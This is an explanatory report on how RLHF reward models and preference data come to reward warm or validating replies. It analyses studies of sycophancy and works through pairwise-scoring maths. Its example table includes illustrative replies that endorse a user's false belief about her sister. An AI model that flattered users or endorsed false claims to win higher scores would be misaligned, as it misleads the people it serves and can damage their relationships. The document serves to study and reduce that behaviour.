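# Reward models that favour caring and validating replies, and how that preference carries over to new prompts

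## What a reward model is, and what counts as warmth or validation

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that reply. Companies that build AI assistants train reward models on records of human choices, then use the number to train the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) calls it the dominant way of fitting language models to human preferences.

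A reward model's score is based on people's choices, so it reflects their tastes. If people tend to pick the gentler or more approving of two replies, the model may learn to score gentleness or approval highly in general, even when the user needs a correction.

### From two replies to a trained assistant

A reward model is trained on preference comparisons, in which a judge reads a prompt and two replies and picks one. The judge may be a hired worker, a chatbot user, or another language model. Developers ask for a choice instead of a score because scores from different judges are hard to compare. Two people who think equally well of a reply may give it seven and five out of ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes replacing scores with choices as the central step of the method.

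Next, developers take an existing language model and give it an output layer that produces a single number, the score, instead of the next word. They adjust the model until the replies judges chose mostly score higher than the ones they rejected. This adjustment usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that a judge picks the first. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces this design through the best-known early systems.

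The assistant then writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. This cycle repeats many times. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from its starting version, because training without this limit tends to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly.

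People can't score every reply the assistant writes during training, because there are too many and each needs a score before the next adjustment. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, trained a small model at Meta for 1,000 steps on a pool of 30,823 prompts, and each prompt required a group of candidate replies, each with its own score. (They scored replies using a language model with written criteria instead of a reward model.) No panel of readers could keep up with that, and commercial runs are far larger. An earlier paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots, aiming for behaviour that a human prefers while asking the human as few questions as possible.

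A comparison records which reply was preferred, but not why. Shan and Shao object to single-number rewards because the number is hard to interpret and combines several qualities of a reply. It doesn't show whether a reply earned points by being correct or by being kind.

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that training assistants on raters' immediate choices does real damage in conversations about people's lives. The reply that feels best in the moment may be the one that agrees, so they argue that assistants trained this way come to confuse supporting a person with supporting what the person believes. That distinction is central to this report. The paper states a position and presents no new measurements. It relies on earlier studies and on episodes such as OpenAI's withdrawal in 2025 of an overly flattering version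 of GPT-4o.

### One message, four replies

A user might write, "My sister and I had a terrible fight last night and I can't stop crying. She missed my birthday dinner. She says the railway cancelled the only evening train, and she even sent me their notice, but I know she stayed away on purpose." If the notice is genuine and the sister had no other way to come, the user's distress is real but her belief is false. An assistant can respond to each in more than one way.

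| | Correcting | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | "The railway cancelled the only evening train, so your sister had no way to reach the dinner. She did not stay away on purpose. Call her and talk about the fight." | "You are right. Your sister stayed away on purpose, and the train was an excuse. Wait for her to apologise before you call her." |
| **Warm** | "I'm so sorry. That sounds like a miserable night, and of course it hurts that she wasn't there. But the railway cancelled the only evening train, so she had no way to reach you. She didn't stay away on purpose. When you feel ready, call her and talk about the fight." | "I'm so sorry. That sounds like a miserable night, and of course it hurts that she wasn't there. You're right about her: she stayed away on purpose, and the train was an excuse. Be kind to yourself, and wait for her to apologise before you call." |

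*Warmth* is gentle, attentive wording, regardless of what the reply says about the user's claim. The two warm replies open with the same words but reach opposite conclusions.

*Acknowledgement* means telling the user that her feeling is understandable, without judging whether her claim is true. For example, "Of course it hurts that she wasn't there" would be just as appropriate if the sister had been in hospital. Clinicians call this validation. *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* defines it as understanding and accepting another person's inner experience, which is distinct from agreeing or approving. *The who and what of validation* defines it for psychotherapy as conveying to another person that her responses make sense in her situation. By either definition, the warm correcting reply fully validates the user, although it tells her that she is wrong about her sister.

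*Endorsement* means telling the user that their claim, plan or conduct is right. The plainest form is "you are right", but a reply can also endorse a false belief by building on it without directly asserting it. If a user wrongly believes that someone chose to stay away, for example, the reply might say, "You could tell her how much it hurt that she chose to stay away." In a subtler case from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the reply calls the science complex and still debated. This sounds neutral, but it doesn't tell the user that the evidence has refuted the claim.

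*Inappropriate agreement* means endorsing a claim that should be corrected or qualified. In the right-hand column of the table, the plain reply does this as much as the warm one.

"Validation" in ordinary English covers both acknowledgement and endorsement, which is much of the trouble with the word.

The table doesn't separate gentle wording from acknowledgement of a feeling, because its warm replies have both. "Distress after a missed birthday is a common reaction" acknowledges a feeling in impersonal language, while "Thank you for telling me, and take all the time you need" is warm but doesn't acknowledge any particular feeling. If a reward model scores the lower row above the upper row, either feature could be responsible.

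Acknowledgement can also go wrong by itself. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well assistants hold up over ten-turn conversations, requires replies to represent the user's experience accurately. An assistant that told the user her sister had traumatised her would fail that requirement, because she reported a fight and a lot of crying but no trauma.

### When agreement is the right answer

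If the trains in the story had run normally and the sister had sent a message admitting that she stayed at home to make a point, "she stayed away on purpose" would be true. The endorsing replies would then have the main fact right and the correcting replies would mislead, even though the user's belief is word for word the same. So nobody can tell from the reply alone whether it was wrong to agree; they also need to know whether the claim is true.

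Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore label the claim before they grade the reply. A claim may be valid, partially valid, invalid (evidence refutes it), unsupported (it could have evidence behind it but does not), or contested among experts. It may also rest on faith or values, in which case evidence is not the right way to judge it, or be unverifiable, like "my boss yelled at me today". An assistant should normally accept an unverifiable claim unless it would worry a mental health professional, as would the belief that large groups of people are coordinating against the user.

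For each claim, they also record the harm if the assistant wrongly agrees and the harm if it wrongly objects. An assistant that wrongly objects avoids flattery but can still hurt the user, for example by talking a patient out of a correct medical decision.

Preferences differ from claims because a user is entitled to like what she likes. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes a poem that the assistant would otherwise judge bad, and who asks whether the assistant likes it too. The assistant can say "I can understand why you like the poem" without conceding anything about its quality, but it would be wrong to call the poem excellent because she likes it. The paper includes a grid of sample replies similar to the one above, with receptive and dismissive ways to keep a judgement or give it up.

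Isley and colleagues thus define the fault as a change in the assistant's own judgement caused by the user's stated view. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn a similar idea into a rule with three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the reply shifts towards it; and the shift makes the reply a worse guide to what is true, for instance because it drops a needed caveat. Politeness, empathy and warm wording do not satisfy the rule on their own. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) is stricter still about false claims and counts an assistant's agreement as sycophantic only if the assistant gives the correct answer without pressure from a user.

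These definitions suit assistants because they separate deference from ignorance. They suit reward models less well, because a reward model scores text that something else wrote, and the text doesn't show whether the writer knew better. We can only check the reply against the claim and the facts, so for a reward model the useful sense of "sycophancy" is inappropriate agreement, much as Bhattacharjee and colleagues define it.

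### The same words for different things

Researchers have not settled on that sense of sycophancy or on any other. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways in which researchers measure it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. That definition concerns endorsement, but other studies count much more as sycophancy.

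The most influential of the broader measures is ELEPHANT, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Social Sycophancy* to detect replies that protect the user's self-image. They define emotional validation and moral endorsement separately but count both as social sycophancy. The eight language models tested offered emotional validation in 76% of replies to requests for advice, compared with 22% for human respondents. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models said the poster had done nothing wrong in 42% of the cases where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. This 42% figure measures endorsement. The 76% figure mostly measures warmth and acknowledgement, but because both count as social sycophancy, a reader could easily take it as evidence that the models approve of three quarters of what people tell them.

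Pulipaka and colleagues tested how much ELEPHANT's validation measure depends on tone. They had one language model write 50 pairs of replies to ELEPHANT's prompts. The replies in each pair shared a warm opening and the same reasoning, but one ended with the conclusion the evidence supported and the other sided with the user. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 96% of the flattering ones. When the same model then gave sound advice in different styles, the scorer flagged 94% of the warm versions and 8% of the cold ones. The scorer therefore detects warmth and acknowledgement fairly well, but its flags don't show whether a reply endorsed anything.

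Another ELEPHANT scorer, which checks whether a reply accepts the user's framing, did separate the matched pairs, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones. It was much less able to tell them apart once the style varied. It flagged between 70% and 84% of the sound replies in four of the five styles and 96% in the fifth, the same rate as for outright flattery. The exact percentages warrant some caution, because one model wrote all of these replies to order and the judge that told sound from flattering more reliably was Pulipaka and colleagues' own. They do not claim that ELEPHANT's scorers fail to measure what they were designed to measure.

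Isley and colleagues reached the same result starting from human-written comments. They took comments from the Reddit forum that told posters they were in the wrong, and had a language model rewrite them to engage more openly with the poster's side. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, so in the terms of the table above, plain correcting replies became warm correcting ones. Their scores for social sycophancy, which combined three ELEPHANT measures with one for positive tone, still rose sharply.

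Other researchers measure the two separately. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five language models to write more warmly. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), describes the measure of warmth, which is how much more likely a text is to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". They tested agreement with false beliefs separately, by adding remarks such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. The warmer models agreed with false beliefs more often. Because the two measurements are independent, this is an empirical finding about those five models. It doesn't show how a reward model would score the four replies to the woman with the missing sister.

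### What to ask of a score

A reward model could give those replies these invented scores: plain correcting 1.0, warm correcting 2.0, plain endorsing 0.4, warm endorsing 1.4. Warmth adds 1.0 and endorsing the false belief subtracts 0.6, so the model ranks the warm endorsing reply above the plain correcting one even though it penalises endorsement. Anyone who compared only those two replies would wrongly conclude that it rewards endorsement. To find out what affects a score, a researcher has to compare replies that differ in one respect at a time.

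This raises three questions. The first is whether the score favours gentle replies and, if so, whether the wording, the acknowledgement or the endorsement raises it. The second is whether the preference comes from the judges who made the choices, the way developers fitted the score to those choices, or the language model from which they built the reward model. The third is whether the preference persists on prompts unlike those in the comparisons. A reward model would still score each of the four replies about the sister even if its judges had only compared answers about recipes and homework.

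## Choosing who or what judges the replies

Developers can take their comparisons from paid raters, from users of a chatbot, or from a rubric judge, which is a language model that marks replies against written criteria. These judges differ in what information they have and in why they might favour a reply that tells the user she is right.

Paid raters work from instructions. In HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. A worker who got the message about the missed birthday dinner would have to imagine being the woman who wrote it, and might then find "you're right about her" more helpful. The worker can't check with the railway either, so they may have to guess whether the woman's belief is false.

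Users know their own situation better than any hired rater, but they also have a stake in it. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type their own prompts, read two replies that usually come from different models, and vote for the one they prefer. Thumbs-up buttons in a commercial chatbot record even less information, and OpenAI used such data in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew.

A rubric judge has no personal stake in the quarrel with the sister, but it applies the criteria as written, including any whose consequences nobody thought through. Language models also tend to score flattering replies higher even when the criteria don't call for it.

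| Judge | What the judge sees | Task | How a preference for validation can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | A prompt and two or more replies | Pick the better reply under written instructions | The rater imagines being the user, can't check the user's story, or shares the user's mistake |
| Product user | The user's own prompt and the replies to it | Pick or approve the reply the user likes | The user's feelings and self-image are at stake |
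| Rubric judge | A prompt, a reply and written criteria | Give the reply a mark | The criteria treat agreement as a form of kindness, or the judging model already leans towards flattery |

### What people chose in three collections

In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues published an audit of how far human judges favour agreement. They examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and a newer collection called Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four replies. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each collection and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim.

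A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then labelled each claim's validity and rated the reply's treatment of it on a seven-point scale, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The scale measures endorsement, so a gentle tone alone should not raise a reply's score.

For each pair, Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether the reply people chose ranked higher on this scale than the one they rejected. The gap in the last column is the share of pairs in which the chosen reply ranked higher minus the share in which it ranked lower.

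| Collection | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak. When one reply agreed more than the other, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Community Alignment's mix of languages doesn't explain its low figure, since the gap among its English examples alone was +0.7.

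None of this amounts to a taste for flattery if the users were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore split the pairs by the kind of claim and by whether it was valid. Some of the resulting gaps, in points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
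| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People favoured agreement when the user had the facts right, as one would hope. The belief that the sister stayed away on purpose belongs in the bottom row. There, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the agreeing reply more strongly than they did for true factual claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. The +23.4 may be imprecise, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any slice with more than 100 comparisons, and in a slice near that minimum chance alone could move the figure by ten points or more.

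The gap also varied with the user's manner. In Chatbot Arena, the gap on valid claims was +21.8 when users signalled that they wanted support or regarded the matter as settled, and +13.4 when they invited criticism. When users invited criticism and were wrong, it fell to −3.5, so voters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. It stayed positive in the other two collections, at +6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Higher stakes made people more cautious about agreement in HH-RLHF, where the gap fell from 12.5 points on low-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes claims, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3.

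If we count only whether a reply agreed inappropriately, the gap shrinks to +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues see this as further evidence that human choices do little to teach flattery. But the gap is small partly because both replies got the same verdict in more than 80% of pairs, and those pairs can't show a preference either way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when a prompt contains a false belief, only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can push the scores of the two groups apart. When exactly one reply in a pair agreed inappropriately, people chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. In the first two collections, this preference is nearly as strong as the one for agreement in general,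 so "weak" is a fair description of how often the problem appears but less fair as a description of people's choices when it does.

People also disliked wrong objections. When exactly one reply in a pair challenged a claim that it should have accepted, Chatbot Arena's voters chose that reply only about 26% of the time, and people in the other two collections chose it around 40% of the time. Some of the general preference for agreeable replies must come from this dislike, and a developer would want to keep that part.

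Three of the paper's authors labelled 299 replies by hand and discussed their disagreements. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275. In the other 24, it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority didn't, so it errs on the strict side. It also matched expert verdicts on 92 of 99 further examples. These checks tested whether the grader can tell if a reply agrees inappropriately, but the main gaps depend on which of two replies agrees more. On that question, two other language models gave the same answer as the default grader on only 54% and 61% of pairs. The gap was still positive in every collection with all three graders, ranging from +7.1 to +10.6 in HH-RLHF, +8.6 to +10.2 in Chatbot Arena and +1.5 to +3.4 in Community Alignment. I think the direction of the overall result is fairly secure, but the result for any single slice is much less so.

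### Earlier findings on the same question

The idea that models learn flattery from human choices comes mainly from Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tagged the replies in HH-RLHF with features such as truthfulness and used a regression to find which features made a reply more likely to be chosen. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, people were more likely to prefer a reply that fitted the user's beliefs when truthfulness and other qualities were held constant.

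Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with ELEPHANT, their test of social sycophancy. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the preferred replies in four preference datasets had slightly higher rates of social sycophancy than the rejected ones.

All three teams find a lean in the same direction, but they disagree about what is being preferred. ELEPHANT's validation scorer responds to warmth and acknowledgement, so slightly higher validation scores among preferred replies could simply mean that people like kind ones. Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring endorsement, because they checked whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. The Meta audit separates claims by validity and found that in HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues also used, the lean towards agreement was about four times as large for valid factual claims as for invalid moral ones. A belief-matching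 effect across the whole collection may therefore include a good deal of justified agreement.

It is also unclear how much these choices affect the finished assistant. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three openly documented model families after each training stage. Before preference training, models are trained to imitate example replies. After that imitation stage, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

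This result weakens the case that raters are to blame, but doesn't rule it out. The three families of assistants were trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and one of the tests, ELEPHANT, is sensitive to warmth. The result covers only how those assistants behaved, so a reward model could still have a strong preference of its own. It does suggest that better judges would solve only part of the problem, because the choice of example replies also contributes to it.

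### Users who trust the advice that flatters them

Chatbot Arena's voters compare two replies and leave. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), from the team behind ELEPHANT, looks at what happens to people who take advice from a flattering assistant. In two of its studies, participants used either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its replies higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

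They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict they had asked about. The researchers examined the replies for a reason and found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. In the story of the birthday dinner, such a reply would leave out the cancelled train. The analysis was exploratory, so this is only a possible explanation.

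Participants gave higher ratings to the assistant that left them less ready to make peace. This is uncomfortable for developers, because a reward model trained on those ratings would have learned the same preference. As Anderson and colleagues note, regret or a mended friendship may come weeks after the user rates the reply, and companies rarely follow up to find out.

Not all user ratings favour flattery, however. Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained when an assistant was overly affirming and again when it became cold. A person can object to flattery in general but still enjoy it in a particular conversation, which is when they rate the reply.

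### How a rubric came to reward agreement

Replacing people with a rubric judge seems to avoid these problems, since a developer can write down exactly what a good reply should do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when the criteria describe something as harmless as supportiveness.

The researchers had the language model Claude Opus write a rubric for each of 20 values, including empathy, courtesy and social harmony. They requested criteria for judging a reply by that value and didn't mention sycophancy. Under the rubric for supportiveness, the judge should favour replies that encourage users and "validate their views", and mark down replies that "challenge the user's position", with no exception for users who are wrong. The warm reply that corrects the woman with the missing sister therefore loses marks, although most people would call it supportive, and the warm reply that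 endorses her view gains them.

Other rubrics also discouraged correcting the user. Under the courtesy rubric, a great reply never contradicts the user, and under the social harmony rubric, the best replies avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. By contrast, the judge using the empathy rubric mostly had to look for replies that validate the user's feelings and make the user feel heard, which a reply can do while still explaining about the train.

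Each value also had an opposite rubric. The opposite rubric for supportiveness called for honest criticism and appropriate doubt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, under each of the 40 rubrics, and one more under a neutral judge. During training, the judge scored eight replies to each prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. It received the user's message, the reply and the rubric, but its instructions didn't specify whether the user's claim was true.

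After 1,000 training steps, the models trained under the value rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts, and those trained under the opposite rubrics on 36.93%. The model trained under the neutral judge did so on 37.89%, about two points below the first group and one point above the second. The rate was higher under the value rubric than under its opposite for all 20 values. The average difference was 0.34 points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, and it was still growing when training stopped.

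Supportiveness produced the largest difference, 5.98 points. Empathy was not among the top five, and even the model trained on the opposite of the empathy rubric scored slightly above neutral. These results fit the idea that requesting endorsement does more harm than requesting acknowledgement, but each rubric had only one training run, so the ranking may be partly due to chance.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected the 20 values for their tendency to encourage sycophancy, so they are not a representative sample. The researchers began with 3,602 labels for values that AI models express in real conversations, had a language model rate how likely each was to encourage sycophancy, and tested 200 of the riskier ones on a simulated judge. They picked the final 20 from those for which the judge chose the sycophantic reply in at least 85% of test cases. When they repeated the training with 20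 values drawn at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others, such as "realistic expectations" and "clinical precision", reduced it.

The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can push a model towards agreement. It doesn't show how often real rubrics do so, and the three points measured in one small model don't indicate how large the effect would be in a commercial system. It didn't use a reward model, but a developer who trained one on the same judge's choices between replies would build the same criteria into its scores.

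### Two conjectures about raters

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why human judges might favour agreement. A rater may choose the more supportive reply without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and choose the reply that agrees because it looks correct. They call the second self-agreement, and say it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since that person is the most likely to hold the belief in the prompt. They conjecture that data from people judging replies to their own prompts will produce reward models and assistants that favour agreement more than data from independent raters would.

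They don't test this, and the Meta audit gives only mixed hints. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, and the very large gap there on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But the overall gap was no larger than in HH-RLHF, and voters who had invited criticism of an invalid claim leaned against agreement. The collections also differ in their topics, their instructions and the models that wrote the replies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of judges writing their own prompts.

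Researchers could run a proper test cheaply by showing the same prompts and pairs of replies to both the people who wrote the prompts and strangers, then counting how often each group picks the agreeing reply when the user is wrong. If self-agreement is the cause, strangers who know the facts should pick it much less often, while strangers who share the mistake should do no better than the prompt writers. If raters just want to be kind, having strangers rate the replies may change little, because they can feel sorry for the woman too.

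The other conjecture, from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, is that raters under sustained strain come to prefer replies that acknowledge distress immediately, validate unconditionally and delay changing the subject. Such raters might reward these qualities whether or not the reply endorses a belief. The Meta audit would largely miss this effect because its scale doesn't measure tone.

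Nobody has measured how often raters choose under strain or how much it affects their choices, but suppose, for illustration, that they make 20% of their choices under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the more validating reply by 15 percentage points. Across the whole collection, that reply then wins 3 percentage points more often. Collecting more choices doesn't remove the shift if the strain persists, because the errors all favour validating replies. Checking whether raters agree with one another may not reveal it either, since people who work for the same contractor under the same conditions could all shift together.

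There is also no direct evidence that preference raters change in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely mainly on reports about content moderators and safety labellers, who see large amounts of violent and abusive material with little support. Some of these workers may also compare chatbot replies, and some preference prompts are themselves distressing, but public sources don't show how common either is.

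The hypothesis's most direct prediction is that raters will increasingly favour unconditionally validating replies as their exposure to distressing material grows. Only a company with records of individual raters can check this. If raters' choices stay stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and changes in instructions, the hypothesis loses much of its support. Outsiders can look for signs of the effect in finished assistants, such as unusually strong validation on prompts about loss or loneliness and ordinary behaviour on other prompts. That would be much weaker evidence, because a company may have designed its assistant to respond this way.

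### Practical choices when collecting comparisons

Instructions are the easiest thing to change. Raters told only to "choose the more helpful reply" must decide whether comfort or correction is more helpful to someone who is upset and mistaken. A developer can instead ask them to judge separately how the reply treats the user and whether it gets the facts right, and can supply facts that raters have no way of finding. The same applies to a judge that follows a rubric. The supportiveness rubric would have been much safer with a sentence saying that a kind correction counts as support. A trial on a few false claims, comparing a warm reply that corrects the claim with a warm reply that endorses it, would have revealed the fault before training.

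The choice of raters is harder to settle on current evidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative pools of annotators, and Community Alignment, which recruited across countries to capture diverse values, had by far the smallest gap. But it also differed in ways other than recruitment. Its American annotators, taken alone, favoured agreement by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims and leaned against it by 14.2 points on contested claims users made about themselves. Both figures are rough because they come from a few hundred comparisons, but neither suggests that a mixed pool is enough by itself.

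Having someone other than the prompt's author rate the replies may help, but it loses the author's knowledge of what she meant and whether the reply answered it. On matters of taste, her preference is also the right one to record. Independent raters make most sense for prompts with claims they can check. A developer could at least record who wrote each prompt, how long the rater had been working and what the rater had seen that day, since this takes little effort and would allow both conjectures to be tested later.

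The balance of valid and invalid user claims matters even when the judges make no mistakes. In 1,000 comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one, the user might be right in 900, where the judges choose agreement, and wrong in 100, where they choose correction. Agreement then wins 90% of the time, so a reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones will most easily learn to score it highly everywhere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this effect and suggest auditing and reweighting the data by validity, topic and the user's openness to criticism. With 500 comparisons of each kind, agreement by itself no longer predicts the winner, and the reward model can do better than chance only by picking up some sign of whether the claim is true. Each added prompt that contains a false claim also needs a reply that corrects it, because the judge can't choose a correction if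 both replies endorse the claim.

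## Turning pairwise choices into a single score

Once the judges have chosen, a developer has to turn the list of winners and losers into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time.

### Fitting the score

Write r(x, A) for the score of reply A to prompt x. Under the formula, a judge's choice depends on the gap between the two scores:

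P(judge picks A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. In the example of the woman whose sister missed her birthday dinner, the warm endorsing reply scored 1.4 and the plain correcting reply scored 1.0, both invented numbers. That gap of 0.4 predicts that 60% of judges would pick the endorsing reply.

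Inverting the formula gives a reply's lead from its probability of winning. If that probability is p, the lead is ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of winning. A reply that wins 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so its lead is ln 3, or about 1.10.

The developer knows the choices and has to find the scores. For any setting of the model's parameters, the formula gives a probability for each recorded choice, and the best setting makes the product of all these probabilities as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign makes smaller values better. Each comparison then contributes

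loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes training a reward model on pairwise choices as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is 0.05 when the chosen reply scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when they tie, and 3.05 when the chosen reply scores 3 points lower.

Training follows the slope of the loss downhill. With Δ for the chosen reply's lead, the slope is

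d(loss)/dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ))

1 − σ(Δ) is the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge didn't make. It is 0.05 when the chosen reply leads by 3, 0.50 at a tie, and 0.95 when the chosen reply trails by 3. Choices that the model predicts confidently therefore hardly change it, close calls change it a good deal, and choices that contradict a confident prediction change it most. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same weighting factor but describes it as largest when the two scores are similar. That is true only among pairs that the model ranks correctly. A pair ranked confidently the wrong way round gets nearly twice the weight of a tie. A rater's careless click can also contradict a confident prediction, and it then changes the model as much as a considered judgement would.

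The size of the update depends on both the prediction error above and the distance between the model's internal representations of the two replies (*When Distance Distracts*, 2025). For the same error, replies with similar representations produce changes that nearly cancel, so the update is weak. This could make it harder to teach a model that kindness and agreement are separate. The best comparison for teaching that is between the warm correcting and warm endorsing replies about the sister, which open with the same words. If the model represents them as similar, it will learn less from comparing them than from comparing a warm reply with a curt one. The paper doesn't test warmth, so this is an extrapolation from its result.

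### Comparing scores only within a prompt

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so a developer could add the same number to the scores of all replies to that prompt without changing any predictions. That means r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) fit the data equally well for any function c of the prompt. Zhao proves this by showing that c(x) appears in both scores and cancels when they are subtracted. The comparisons therefore determine how far apart the scores of two replies to a prompt should be, but not where the pair sits on the scale.

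If a reply about grief scores 5 and a reply about spreadsheets scores 1, that doesn't show that the reply about grief is better. A high score also doesn't show that a reply is good, since judges may have picked it over something worse.

Comparing average scores across different mixes of prompts can make a reward model's preference for warmth look much larger than it is. Suppose a reward model gives plain replies 5.0 on grief prompts and 0.0 on spreadsheet prompts, and gives warm replies 0.2 more in both cases. If 90% of the warm replies in a sample answer grief prompts, but only 10% of the plain ones do, the warm replies average 4.7 and the plain ones 0.5. The difference between these averages is 4.2, although warmth adds only 0.2 on either kind of prompt.

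A general preference for warm or validating replies has to be measured by averaging score differences between two replies to the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues centre the scores within each prompt before analysing them, which removes c(x). When they compare the size of gaps across prompts, they also divide by the spread of scores for each prompt. Comparisons between reward models need similar care, because a gap of 1 may be large in one model and ordinary in another.

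### One bonus for two kinds of prompt

Differences between replies to the same prompt can still mislead if the model applies the same difference to every prompt. In an invented dataset, each comparison pairs a plain reply with one that has a validating line, such as "It makes complete sense that you see it this way." In 80% of the comparisons, the user is in distress and the line acknowledges her feelings. In the other 20%, she holds a false belief and the line endorses it. Raters prefer the validating reply 75% of the time on the distress prompts, but only 40% on the false-belief prompts.

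Now fit the simplest possible reward model, which gives every validating reply a bonus b and every plain reply nothing. The validating reply wins 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.68 of all comparisons, so the average loss is

L(b) = −0.68 log σ(b) − 0.32 log(1 − σ(b))

Its slope is σ(b) − 0.68, which is zero when σ(b) = 0.68. The best bonus is therefore ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75.

| Prompts | Share of comparisons | Validating reply wins | Raters' log-odds | Lead from a single bonus | Lead when the bonus can vary |
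|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 80% | 75% | +1.10 | +0.75 | +1.10 |
| False belief | 20% | 40% | −0.41 | +0.75 | −0.41 |

On the false-belief prompts, raters chose the plain reply 60% of the time, so the log-odds of their choosing the validating reply were ln(0.40 / 0.60), about −0.41. The model instead scores the validating reply 0.75 higher, which predicts that it will win 68% of the time. The score difference therefore has the wrong sign on prompts where agreement does harm, even though the raters mostly chose well on them.

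A slightly more complex model avoids the error. Let f be 1 if the prompt contains a false belief and 0 otherwise, and let the validating reply's lead be b + c·f. Statisticians call c·f an interaction because it makes the effect of the wording depend on the prompt. The best fit, b = 1.10 and c = −1.50, reproduces the raters' log-odds on both kinds of prompt.

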